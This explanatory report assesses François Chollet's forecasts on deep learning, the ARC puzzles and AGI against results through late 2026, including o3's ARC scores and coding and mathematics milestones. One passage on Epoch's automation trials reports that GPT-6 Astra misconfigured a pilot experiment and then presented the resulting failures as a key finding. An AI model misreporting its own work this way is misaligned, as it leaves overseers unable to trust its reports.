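# François Chollet's predictions about deep learning and AGI, and how they have turned out

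## What did Chollet predict, and how can the predictions be checked?

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher best known for creating Keras, a software library for building neural networks, which he released in 2015. He spent nine years at Google. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and new to machines. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest offering more than $1 million for programs that could solve such puzzles. He later co-founded the AI company Ndea. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights step by step to reduce error. Chollet's forecasts drew attention partly because he worked in this field himself, yet doubted that scaling up deep learning would produce artificial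 general intelligence (AGI). He published ARC as a test of that doubt, and anyone could try to beat it.

In June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on his doubts about deep learning in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet answered that he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. Both claims can be true only if "intelligence" means something other than being good at many things, as it does for Chollet.

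### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop illustrated the difference by saying that a person can learn a new card game in about an hour, while researchers who had built a champion at one game had to start again with new algorithms for the next. His claim about the researchers is overstated, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm. But AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each, which counts against its intelligence on Chollet's view.

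The formal definition, which ARC Prize still uses, makes intelligence "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Four ingredients go into it:

- **Scope of tasks:** the range of problems over which one measures the system. A wide scope is what makes intelligence general.
- **Priors:** whatever the system has before it starts learning, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
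- **Experience:** the data and practice the system gets.
- **Generalization difficulty:** how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met.

The formula is roughly generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over the tasks in scope. Suppose two programs both solve 90% of a new kind of puzzle, one after three examples and the other after three million. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the program that needed three examples is far more intelligent. Chollet distrusts most test scores because a developer with unlimited training data can, in ARC Prize's phrase, "buy" skill for a system, and no one can tell from the score alone.

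Nobody can calculate an actual number from this formula, because Chollet expressed its quantities in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that length. ARC is the practical substitute. Efficiency also may not be all that people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, welcomes the definition as a good step and accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it.

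Two years earlier, in the Keras blog essay *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), Chollet had drawn a related distinction between local generalization, which means coping only with inputs close to the training data, and extreme generalization, which means adapting to radically new situations from little or no data. Using the example of a moon landing, he argued that a deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, because it has to see examples packed closely around every case it will face. People worked out the physics and needed one launch or a few. The 2019 paper put broad generalization between these two, defining it as the ability to handle unforeseen situations within one wide area of activity.

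Chollet held that deep networks are smooth curves fitted to data, so even very large ones can handle only inputs close to their training data. Most of his forecasts about deep learning follow from that belief.

### What an ARC puzzle asks for

A puzzle in the original 2019 ARC set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and must draw the output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and the original rules allow three attempts.

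Here is a small invented puzzle of the same kind. Dots are empty cells, B is blue and R is red. Inputs are on the left and outputs on the right.

```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3

BB...   RR...      .B...   .B...      BB...   BB...
BB...   RR...      .....   .....      B..B.   B..R.
.....   .....      ...BB   ...RR      ..BBB   ..RRR
...B.   ...B.      ....B   ....R      ...B.   ...B.
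.....   .....      .....   .....      .....   .....

Test input

....B
BBB..
B....
...BB
.....
```

Many rules fit the first example. The shape that turns red could be the one on the left, the one at the top, or any block of four cells. None of these rules fits the second example, where the red shape is on the right, lower down, and made of three cells. The rules that fit both examples include "colour the largest shape" and "colour every shape with more than one cell". The third example rules out the latter, because the three-cell corner piece that turned red in the second example stays blue when there is a bigger, five-cell cross. So the rule is to colour the largest shape, and in the test input the four-cell piece on the left turns red while the other two shapes stay blue.

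A person does this in seconds, mostly without noticing the rules they discard. They only need to know that touching cells form an object and that objects have sizes that can be compared. Chollet calls this core knowledge and told Patel that any four- or five-year-old has it. The program that solves a typical ARC puzzle is also short. In his view, the puzzle is a test because the solver has never met its rule before and cannot fetch it from memory. Even the small example above adds something new in the test, which contains three shapes where every training pair contains two. A solver that had learned only to pick the bigger of two shapes would have to extend that rule.

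### The forecasts

Chollet's public forecasts run from 2012 to 2026. Two early ones concern the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI designs better AI, with each generation improving faster than the last. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argues against the idea, and his website lists another essay on the subject, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, from November 2017. His June 2024 forecasts come from the Patel interview and concern large language models (LLMs), networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. He made his December 2024 forecast alongside the ARC results of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

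| Date | Forecast, in short | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | A self-improving AI would see its intelligence "stagnate soon enough, rather than explode" | None |
| July 2017 | Programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning are out of reach for deep learning, "no matter how much data you throw at them" | None |
| November 2017 | Belief in an intelligence explosion rests on a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems | None |
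| June 2024 | "Pretty skeptical" that an LLM will score 80% on ARC within a year | June 2025 |
| June 2024 | "In five years, there will be more software engineers than there are today" | June 2029 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-2, the coming second version of the puzzles, will still be hard for o3 | Release of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Estimates of when AGI will arrive | The estimated dates |

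### How to judge them

Chollet's dated forecasts are the easiest to check, at least in the sense that we know when to check them. His forecast about software engineers is for June 2029, so hiring in 2026 can't settle it. He made it in reply to a question about whether AI might automate all remote jobs within five years, and his reason was that LLMs cannot handle new problems. The forecast is a weak test of that belief. The number of engineers could rise even if AI wrote nearly all the code, provided demand for software grew fast enough. It could also fall because of a recession unrelated to AI.

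One clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, but years without one don't prove it. Chollet's wording often makes it hard to decide what would count as a counterexample. In one sentence of the Keras essay he wrote about "current deep learning techniques", meaning those of 2017. A few lines later he wrote about deep learning models in general, with no limit on data. A modern network that writes good software refutes the general claim but not the claim about 2017 techniques. Similarly, Chollet allowed in the 2012 essay that a self-improving AI might progress exponentially at first, before the slowdown. Several years of acceleration would therefore be consistent with his model, which makes it very hard to refute early enough to be useful.

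Some of Chollet's claims look like predictions but are definitions. He told Patel that LLMs could decode a Caesar cipher (a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) for common shifts such as three or five but would fail at nine, which anyone with access to a model could check. It is much less clear what result could have changed his mind about a set of school mathematics problems he called "a memorization benchmark". Patel objected that whenever a model did deal with something new, Chollet just called it interpolation, or filling in between examples the model already had. Chollet replied that interpolation cannot handle every kind of novelty, because if it could, LLMs would already be AGI, but this assumes much of what he was trying to show.

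Chollet gave a more testable answer when Patel asked what would change his mind. He wanted a "critical mass" of cases in which a model meets a task that is truly new relative to its training data and adapts on the spot. This can be checked only loosely, because he gave no number and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has trained on. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills also leaves more open to evidence than he sometimes suggested. He said that enlarging an LLM does not raise its intelligence "one bit", but later in the same conversation he agreed that bigger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, as long as the patterns resemble what they already know. By his definition, that is at least a small gain in intelligence, and researchers can measure how far it extends to unfamiliar tasks.

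Chollet seldom attaches probabilities to his predictions, so he can't be given a calibration score, the usual measure for forecasters, which checks whether the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. "Pretty skeptical" could mean a 5% chance or a 30% chance, and he hedged further by adding, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." Counting hits and misses in the table wouldn't mean much either, because the forecasts overlap and several share a single premise.

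Most of the remaining disputes come from how people use two words, one of which is "LLM". In June 2024 Chollet described the usual LLM as a frozen model that answers a prompt without changing to suit the task. The best language-model results on ARC at the time came from Jack Cole, who retrained a small model on each puzzle while solving it. Chollet called this a branch of "LLM approaches" but also said it supplied something LLMs lacked, so he used the word in both a wide and a narrow sense in the same interview. The difference became important six months later, when o3 scored 75.7% on ARC within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

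"LLM" is best read as listeners would have understood it in 2024, which includes a language model trained further to reason at length. This report mentions the narrower reading, which excludes such models, where it changes the result. Patel told Chollet that people who believed in scaling expected reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extra computing at the time of answering to be fairly simple additions to an LLM. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". Anyone who defends the ARC forecast by saying that o3 is more than an LLM therefore has to explain how OpenAI solved the hard part so quickly.

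Predictions about "AGI" are harder to check because the term has more than one meaning. Chollet means a system that learns any new task about as efficiently as a human does. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that the more popular meaning is a system that can do most of the economically useful work people do, and that the models of 2024 might already be "within spitting distance" of it. Chollet conceded to Patel that memorization could automate almost any job, as long as the job never changed. AI could therefore do most paid work without being AGI in his sense, and without counting against his claim that scaling does not lead to AGI.

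The gap between the two meanings showed in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of the model GPT-6 Astra. As the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them named a definition or a test. Chollet has both, so his critics can be specific. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, warns that his may be too narrow, because a benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Recent models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, but *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems.

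An ARC score is therefore evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense, but doesn't measure it. He accepted this before the high scores came in, telling Patel that a model trained on hundreds of millions of generated puzzles could do well simply because those puzzles overlapped with the test. But he also said that a model reaching 80% within a year would "quite possibly" mean that LLMs were on track for AGI, preferably if nobody had trained it to anticipate the test. Because he stated that condition in advance, it is fair to apply it to the results that followed. Reasons he first gave after seeing a result deserve less weight.

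## Was he right that deep learning could not program or reason?

Chollet's clearest mistake was his forecast about programming. In 2017 he said that deep learning could not learn to program, however much data a developer had, but by late 2026 deep networks were writing most of the new code at leading AI companies. His forecast about reasoning is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as reasoning. But he gave an argument for why deep learning would be limited, and we can work out which step of it failed.

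### The argument

In the Keras essay, Chollet began by explaining that any input to a network, whether text or an image, first becomes a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points by a simple rule, and together the layers produce a complicated movement. Chollet compared this to uncrumpling a ball of paper, where many simple finger movements flatten the sheet and separate points that had been pressed together.

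Gradient descent trains a network by making small adjustments to its weights. This works only if small changes have small effects, so the network's whole transformation from inputs to outputs has to be smooth. Chollet concluded that a network can learn a task only if training can find such a transformation in a network of practical size and the developer has examples that densely cover the whole range of inputs.

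He argued that most programs fail one condition or the other. One example is a program that reports whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so every example's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer, and interpolating between known examples produces nonsense. Chollet's own example was sorting a list, which he called "tremendously difficult" for a deep network to learn. He thought that programming, the scientific method and long-term planning all needed this kind of step-by-step procedure, and that more layers and more data would relieve the problem only superficially.

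Chollet's clearest test case was a software product. He held that even with hundreds of thousands or millions of product managers' descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers wrote to meet it, nobody could train a model "to simply read a product description and generate the appropriate codebase". Assuming such a large supply of exactly the right data makes the claim bold and easy to check.

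### Code, mathematics and planning in 2026

Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 90% of its new code, according to a headline in Ben Linford's newsletter issue *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (2026). This doesn't settle the product-manager case, since engineers might have specified every change in detail. Building something large from a description is closer to what Chollet ruled out. According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Anthropic's November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, built an operating system from scratch.

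FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures the quality of AI-written code by whether a software project's maintainer would accept the change, a stricter standard than whether the code runs. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison. A failure rate of about half would worry an employer, but Chollet had said that deep learning could not do this at all, and the result refutes that claim.

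The mathematical results are even harder to explain as retrieval. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. The model could not have retrieved this answer from its training data, because nobody had it. It presumably used techniques from that data, but mathematicians also use techniques they have learned from others. Chollet himself told Patel that people proving theorems are guided by the shape of proofs they have seen before.

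At least one result from games suggests progress in planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. But planning is easier in a game with fixed rules than in a company or a laboratory, and Epoch has also tested models on ordinary office work.

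*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on a test of six models. The organization that ran the test gave them tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. On average, Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

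*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a failure in an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking that the experimental setup works is one of the most basic parts of the scientific method, and Chollet's doubts have held up better here than on programming.

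Still, Epoch's result is weak support for the 2017 claim. A task counts as failed unless the work meets the whole standard, so a score of 82% is a failure. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, which is partly why the models failed every task. Fable 5.1 had averaged only 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, its successor closed about half of the remaining gap within weeks.

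AI agents did worse on freelance work, at least until the middle of the year. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests them on real paid projects from freelance platforms. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still under 5% by mid-2026. These figures don't include models released that autumn.

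The kinds of mistakes that models make have also changed. Chollet warned in 2017 that networks would "break in the most absurd ways" on anything that departed from their training data. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) found that Fable 5.2 was still much worse than people at parts of many tasks. But these gaps no longer came from simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe.

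### Did he mean only the networks of 2017?

Chollet's defenders can say that he was writing about networks that turn an input into an output in a single pass, and that today's models work differently. An LLM runs its network to produce one token, adds that token to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The text serves as a scratchpad, and the model can take more steps on problems that need them. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let them run code.

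Chollet had recommended something like this. In *The future of deep learning*, the second of his 2017 posts, published on the Keras blog, he wrote that recurrent networks, which repeat the same transformation in a loop, were slightly less limited than ordinary ones. He also wanted future models to have branches, variables and long-term storage. A model that keeps notes and runs Python it has written has all of these.

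That is a fair account of how developers got round the limit, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. The network inside a 2026 model is still a stack of differentiable layers trained by gradient descent. Chollet also kept applying the limit long after 2017. In June 2024, when LLMs already produced text one token at a time, he told Patel that they could manage only local generalization because "the substrate of your model is a big parametric curve". He said that going further required a different type of model.

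Chollet's mistake was to infer the limits of a whole system from the limits of one pass through its network. A single pass may be smooth, but picking a token is a discrete choice, and a long chain of such choices can carry out a procedure that no single pass could. Smoothness also limits a network less than he suggested. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was at least as sceptical of deep learning as Chollet, but in *Deep Learning*, a critical survey from the turn of 2018, he granted that with infinite data a deep network could in principle represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. He thought the difficulty was learning the mapping from the limited data that developers actually have.

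Chollet's other condition, closely packed examples, has held up better. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, so labs can give models huge amounts of practice, and models have improved greatly at both. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from Chollet's account of how networks learn. But if that account explains the pattern, the obstacle was a shortage of suitable data, and Chollet had written that no amount of data would help.

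### What he expected instead

Chollet called the second post speculative and said he didn't expect its predictions to be completely right. He identified what deep learning lacked more accurately than he predicted how developers would add it.

| Expectation in 2017 | Situation in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of interest in program synthesis | Writing programs is a major use of AI | Right |
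| Hybrids of search and learned intuition | Common in mathematics and games; general models rely mostly on one network that can call tools | Partly right |
| Training that goes beyond backpropagation | Reinforcement learning is now standard, but backpropagation still computes the weight changes | Mostly wrong |
| Machines design the architecture | People designed the transformer, which still dominates | Wrong so far |
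| A global library of reusable subroutines | Reuse is everywhere, mainly through large pretrained networks | Partly right |
| Generating source code directly is less tractable than building augmented networks | Models write source code directly | Wrong |

Program synthesis connects the first and last rows. It means searching automatically for a program that meets a specification, often a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Chollet expected researchers to combine it with deep learning by generating neural networks that had loops and other programming operations built in. He thought this "should be far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of text, including code, and the networks learned to write Python. The field he had backed did take off, but through direct generation of source code, which he had considered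 less promising.

Chollet told Patel in 2024 that the hybrid's outer structure would be a program search, with deep learning suggesting the next step and judging progress. Today's coding agents are closer to the reverse, since the language model controls the process and calls ordinary programs. People disagree about how much search a reasoning model such as o3 does internally.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to the error. Chollet wrote that it could not remain "the method of choice" for training, then softened this to say that it could not be enough on its own. The softer claim is defensible, because he listed certain reinforcement learning methods among the ways to train systems that are not differentiable, and labs now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. But even then, the reward only determines which outputs to encourage, and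 backpropagation is still used to work out how to adjust the weights.

Chollet seems to have been wrong about which parts of machine learning would be automated first. In the Keras blog post, he expected machines to take over the design of networks soon, but thought preparing data would be hard to automate because it takes domain knowledge and a clear idea of what the engineer wants. Coding agents are now fairly good at working with data, but years of automated searches have not replaced the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017. AI now does a growing share of the labs' research, though, and may yet change that.

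Chollet's prediction about a library of subroutines is the hardest to score. He imagined a system that would detect when it was solving the same sub-problem repeatedly, store a general version of the solution and reuse it elsewhere. Nobody runs a global library like that. But in 2024 he told Patel that LLMs have to compress their knowledge, so they store reusable bits of programs and build new ones from them. By that description, gradient descent had produced something much like his library inside the weights of a single network.

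### Diminishing returns

In December 2017, Chollet wrote that for most problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his paper and cited Chollet among the leading figures who had begun to imply that deep learning was approaching a wall. The remark seems to conflict with what Chollet told Patel six and a half years later, that scaling "will keep paying off".

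The two statements are compatible, since returns can diminish without disappearing, and the first statement covered only problems in which the big jump had already happened. He had a point about image classification, where the winning error rate in the yearly ImageNet contest fell from about 15% in 2012 to about 2% in 2017, leaving very little to gain. But the remark was a poor guide to where computer vision was heading. Over the following years, networks went from labelling pictures to answering questions about them and producing new ones, and increases in scale contributed a great deal to that progress.

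Chollet's account of his own record is fair in that he did expect deep learning to be valuable. His 2017 essay calls it "a game-changer for essentially every industry". But he did not expect it to be valuable in programming, where the gains have turned out to be among the largest.

### Three claims about language models from June 2024

The Caesar cipher was the easiest of these to test. Chollet expected LLMs to fail at a shift of nine because they had memorized only the common shifts. At a shift of nine, HELLO becomes QNUUX, and anyone who understands the method can decode it by counting back nine letters instead of three. A few weeks after the interview, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy published *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), in which they asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode such ciphers step by step. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26%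 to 70%, depending on how probable the decoded text was. They concluded that the models used both memorization and a probabilistic kind of genuine reasoning, so Chollet was right that memorization helped but wrong that the models did nothing else. For a model that can run code, it now hardly matters which shifts it has memorized, because it can write a decoder that takes the shift as a variable.

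Chollet made the second claim when Patel asked how soon a boss would notice that a new programmer was really an LLM. "Probably on the first day," he said. He was very likely right about the models of mid-2024, which answered prompts well but were poor at working through a large codebase alone. Opinions of the newest models vary. After trying GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of, the newsletter Latent Space placed the model in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering benchmarks, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a benchmark of economically valuable work, but they called it bad at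 software engineering.

None of this tests whether a boss would notice. An attentive one probably still would, if only because models write faster than any human can type. Chollet's reason matters more than his answer. He said that if LLMs could really develop software for problems they had never seen, "you would not need software engineers anymore". Models now do a good deal of that, and the companies that build them still employ engineers.

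His third claim, that there would be more software engineers in June 2029 than five years earlier, remains open. He named no country and no source for the count. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers at about 1.9 million in 2024, which gives a baseline. In 2025 it projected growth of 15% by 2034, but that is another forecast, made before the coding agents of 2026 existed. Adoption is so uneven that much of any effect on jobs may still be to come. Van Eyck (2026) reported in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* that agents now open more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) than people do at the companies furthest ahead, while the median company pays twelve dollars for an AI seat.

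## How long did ARC resist language models, and how did he explain o3?

Chollet's forecast about ARC is the easiest of his June 2024 claims to score because it included a number and a deadline. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and OpenAI's o3 did so in six months. The implications for his wider views depend on how o3 reached that score, and Chollet's explanation looks doubtful.

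### The record up to June 2024

Language models did poorly on ARC for more than four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while, according to ARC Prize, brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. In that kind of search, a programmer writes one or two hundred simple operations, and a computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the right output. Chollet told Patel that such programs, which used no deep learning, were still close to the best score.

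Jack Cole achieved the best score, about 35%, with a model of only 240 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the leading models. He first trained it on millions of computer-generated puzzles in the style of ARC, then retrained it on each test puzzle. Chollet said that without the second step, the score fell to 1% or 2%. He saw the method as a shallow kind of program synthesis, in which the network already holds millions of building blocks and the retraining fits a few of them together.

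This was the position when the interview with Chollet's forecast came out on 11 June 2024. Patel pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly and then rapidly approached 100% once a technique began to work, and asked why ARC would be different. Chollet called that an empirical question. He gave the same answer when Patel said that friends who expected AGI soon thought developers could supply the missing reasoning within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Chollet thought this would be the hard part.

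Within days, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that his system had used GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, to solve 50% of a sample of the public test puzzles. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and the system ran them all on the example pairs. It picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what they had got wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It then chose the final answers by a vote among the programs that fitted every example. In Greenblatt's tests, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score.

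Greenblatt presented this as a record, but it probably wasn't one. Commenters pointed out that Cole's score of about 34% came from a private set of puzzles that seems to be harder, and that a comparable earlier system had scored about 52% on the public set. Greenblatt accepted the correction. ARC Prize later reported a score of 43% for the method, using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

The result still challenged Chollet's claim that LLMs do not put together new programs on the spot. Greenblatt argued that nobody could get 50% on ARC by checking a few thousand random Python programs. GPT-4o's programs must have been much closer to the right rule than random ones, so the model must have been learning something from the examples in front of it. Chollet answered that generating programs and checking them with an interpreter is program synthesis, the approach he had been recommending. This was consistent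 with his earlier statement to Patel that adding a code interpreter would be legitimate. But if an LLM with access to Python counts as the hybrid system he wanted, that system was much easier to build than he had implied.

### The o3 test

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published its results the same day. The semi-private puzzles, which are not on the internet, matter most.

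| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are rough estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for this version of o3. ARC Prize used the prices of related models instead and has revised its estimates twice. The $167 figure seems to be left over from the first revision, because 111 million tokens at the price used for the other rows would come to about $22 a puzzle. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle.

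On the semi-private puzzles, o3 passed 80% only at the expensive setting, but Chollet had set no limit on cost, so the forecast failed. His condition that nobody should have trained the model to anticipate the test doesn't change that. OpenAI said it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of generated puzzles he had warned about, and he had accepted that a model would need some practice with ARC-like material. OpenAI gave no further details, though, and ARC Prize did not get to test a version without the training, so nobody outside the company knows how much it helped.

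The o3 released to customers was weaker. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power available to it, tuned for chat and not directly trained on ARC. With so many changes, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. In April 2025, two months before Chollet's deadline, the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested was therefore still well below 80%. Chollet had been asked what LLMs would be able to do, though his forecast could be called nearly right if it is read as being about products.

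### Was o3 a program search?

Chollet at first gave o3 generous credit, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating and that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of LLMs, their inability to recombine learned knowledge to handle new tasks. He also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", because GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computing.

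That second claim rests on his account of how o3 works. An ordinary LLM, he suggested, stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that best matches the prompt. He thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, with another model judging which were promising. Each chain of thought would be a program written in English. Chollet said this was speculation. If he was right, o3 was close to the hybrid of search and learned intuition he had long recommended, with two differences: nobody can run and check English instructions as they can Python, and o3 needed examples of reasoning written by human experts.

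OpenAI's own descriptions are simpler. When it announced o1, the predecessor of o3, in September 2024, it said the model had learned to use its chain of thought well through large-scale reinforcement learning. The day OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning further. OpenAI has commercial reasons to leave things out, but its researchers knew how the model worked, while Chollet was guessing.

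A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base language model and rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in a set format, without first showing it any human-written reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to go back and check its own work. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses, but reported that it could not get it to work well at scale. So a reasoning model needs neither explicit search nor human-written examples of reasoning. But R1-Zero scored only about 14% on ARC-AGI-1, so its training method alone doesn't explain o3's score.

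Chollet's main evidence that o3 was running a search was the number of tokens it used, which ran to tens of millions on a single puzzle. ARC Prize's figures suggest a simpler explanation. Both semi-private runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the expensive run looks like the cheap run repeated about 170 times, with some way of choosing a final answer. The cheap run already scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle. o3 could still have been searching within each sample, but the token count isn't evidence that it was.

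Chollet was surely right that o3 searches, in the loose sense that it tries an idea in its chain of thought, notices when it fails and tries another. The developer Simon Willison, who found Chollet's analysis the most insightful coverage of o3, wasn't sure that o3 still counted as an LLM. In April 2025 ARC Prize still thought that standard methods couldn't easily explain how far the released model was ahead of other systems that write a single chain of thought, though it too called its alternative explanations speculative. But if an LLM learns to search this way when developers reward correct answers, nobody had to invent a new architecture. Patel's friends had described almost exactly this, and had expected it to take a couple of years.

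Chollet was right that making the base model bigger would not be enough. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he later said GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10% on ARC. He credited the real progress to test-time adaptation, meaning methods that let a model search, reason at length or retrain itself while solving a task. His account is accurate, but it doesn't count against Patel's friends, who had also said that scaling was not all you need. They and Chollet disagreed about how hard the remaining work would be.

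Chollet gave a third explanation on 6 January 2025, in a statement that Willison also reproduces. He now stressed that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence. Passing it, he said, showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed "rather little" about how intelligent a system was. This view has some support. ARC Prize had reported in December 2024 that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles, and nobody thought those entries were close to AGI. Failing a simple test can also be more informative than passing it, as when a learner driver is asked to read a number plate.

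Chollet had called the puzzles simple before o3 too, but in June 2024 he also told Patel that a system that solved ARC with only core knowledge would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI". In his January statement, he gave success much less weight. He also played down his own concession, because going from no fluid intelligence to some is a big step. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs, which is closer to what he said before o3 than just after it.

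### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In the same post as the o3 results, Chollet wrote that early data suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting. He was right about o3 by a wide margin, although the released model was not the version he had written about, and his own team was designing the test. His claim about people is harder to check because he predicted the score of a smart person, while the figure from ARC Prize's trials, about 60%, is for the average person.

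| Version | Released | Early frontier score | Later frontier score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 2.9% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup, September 2026) | 5 months |

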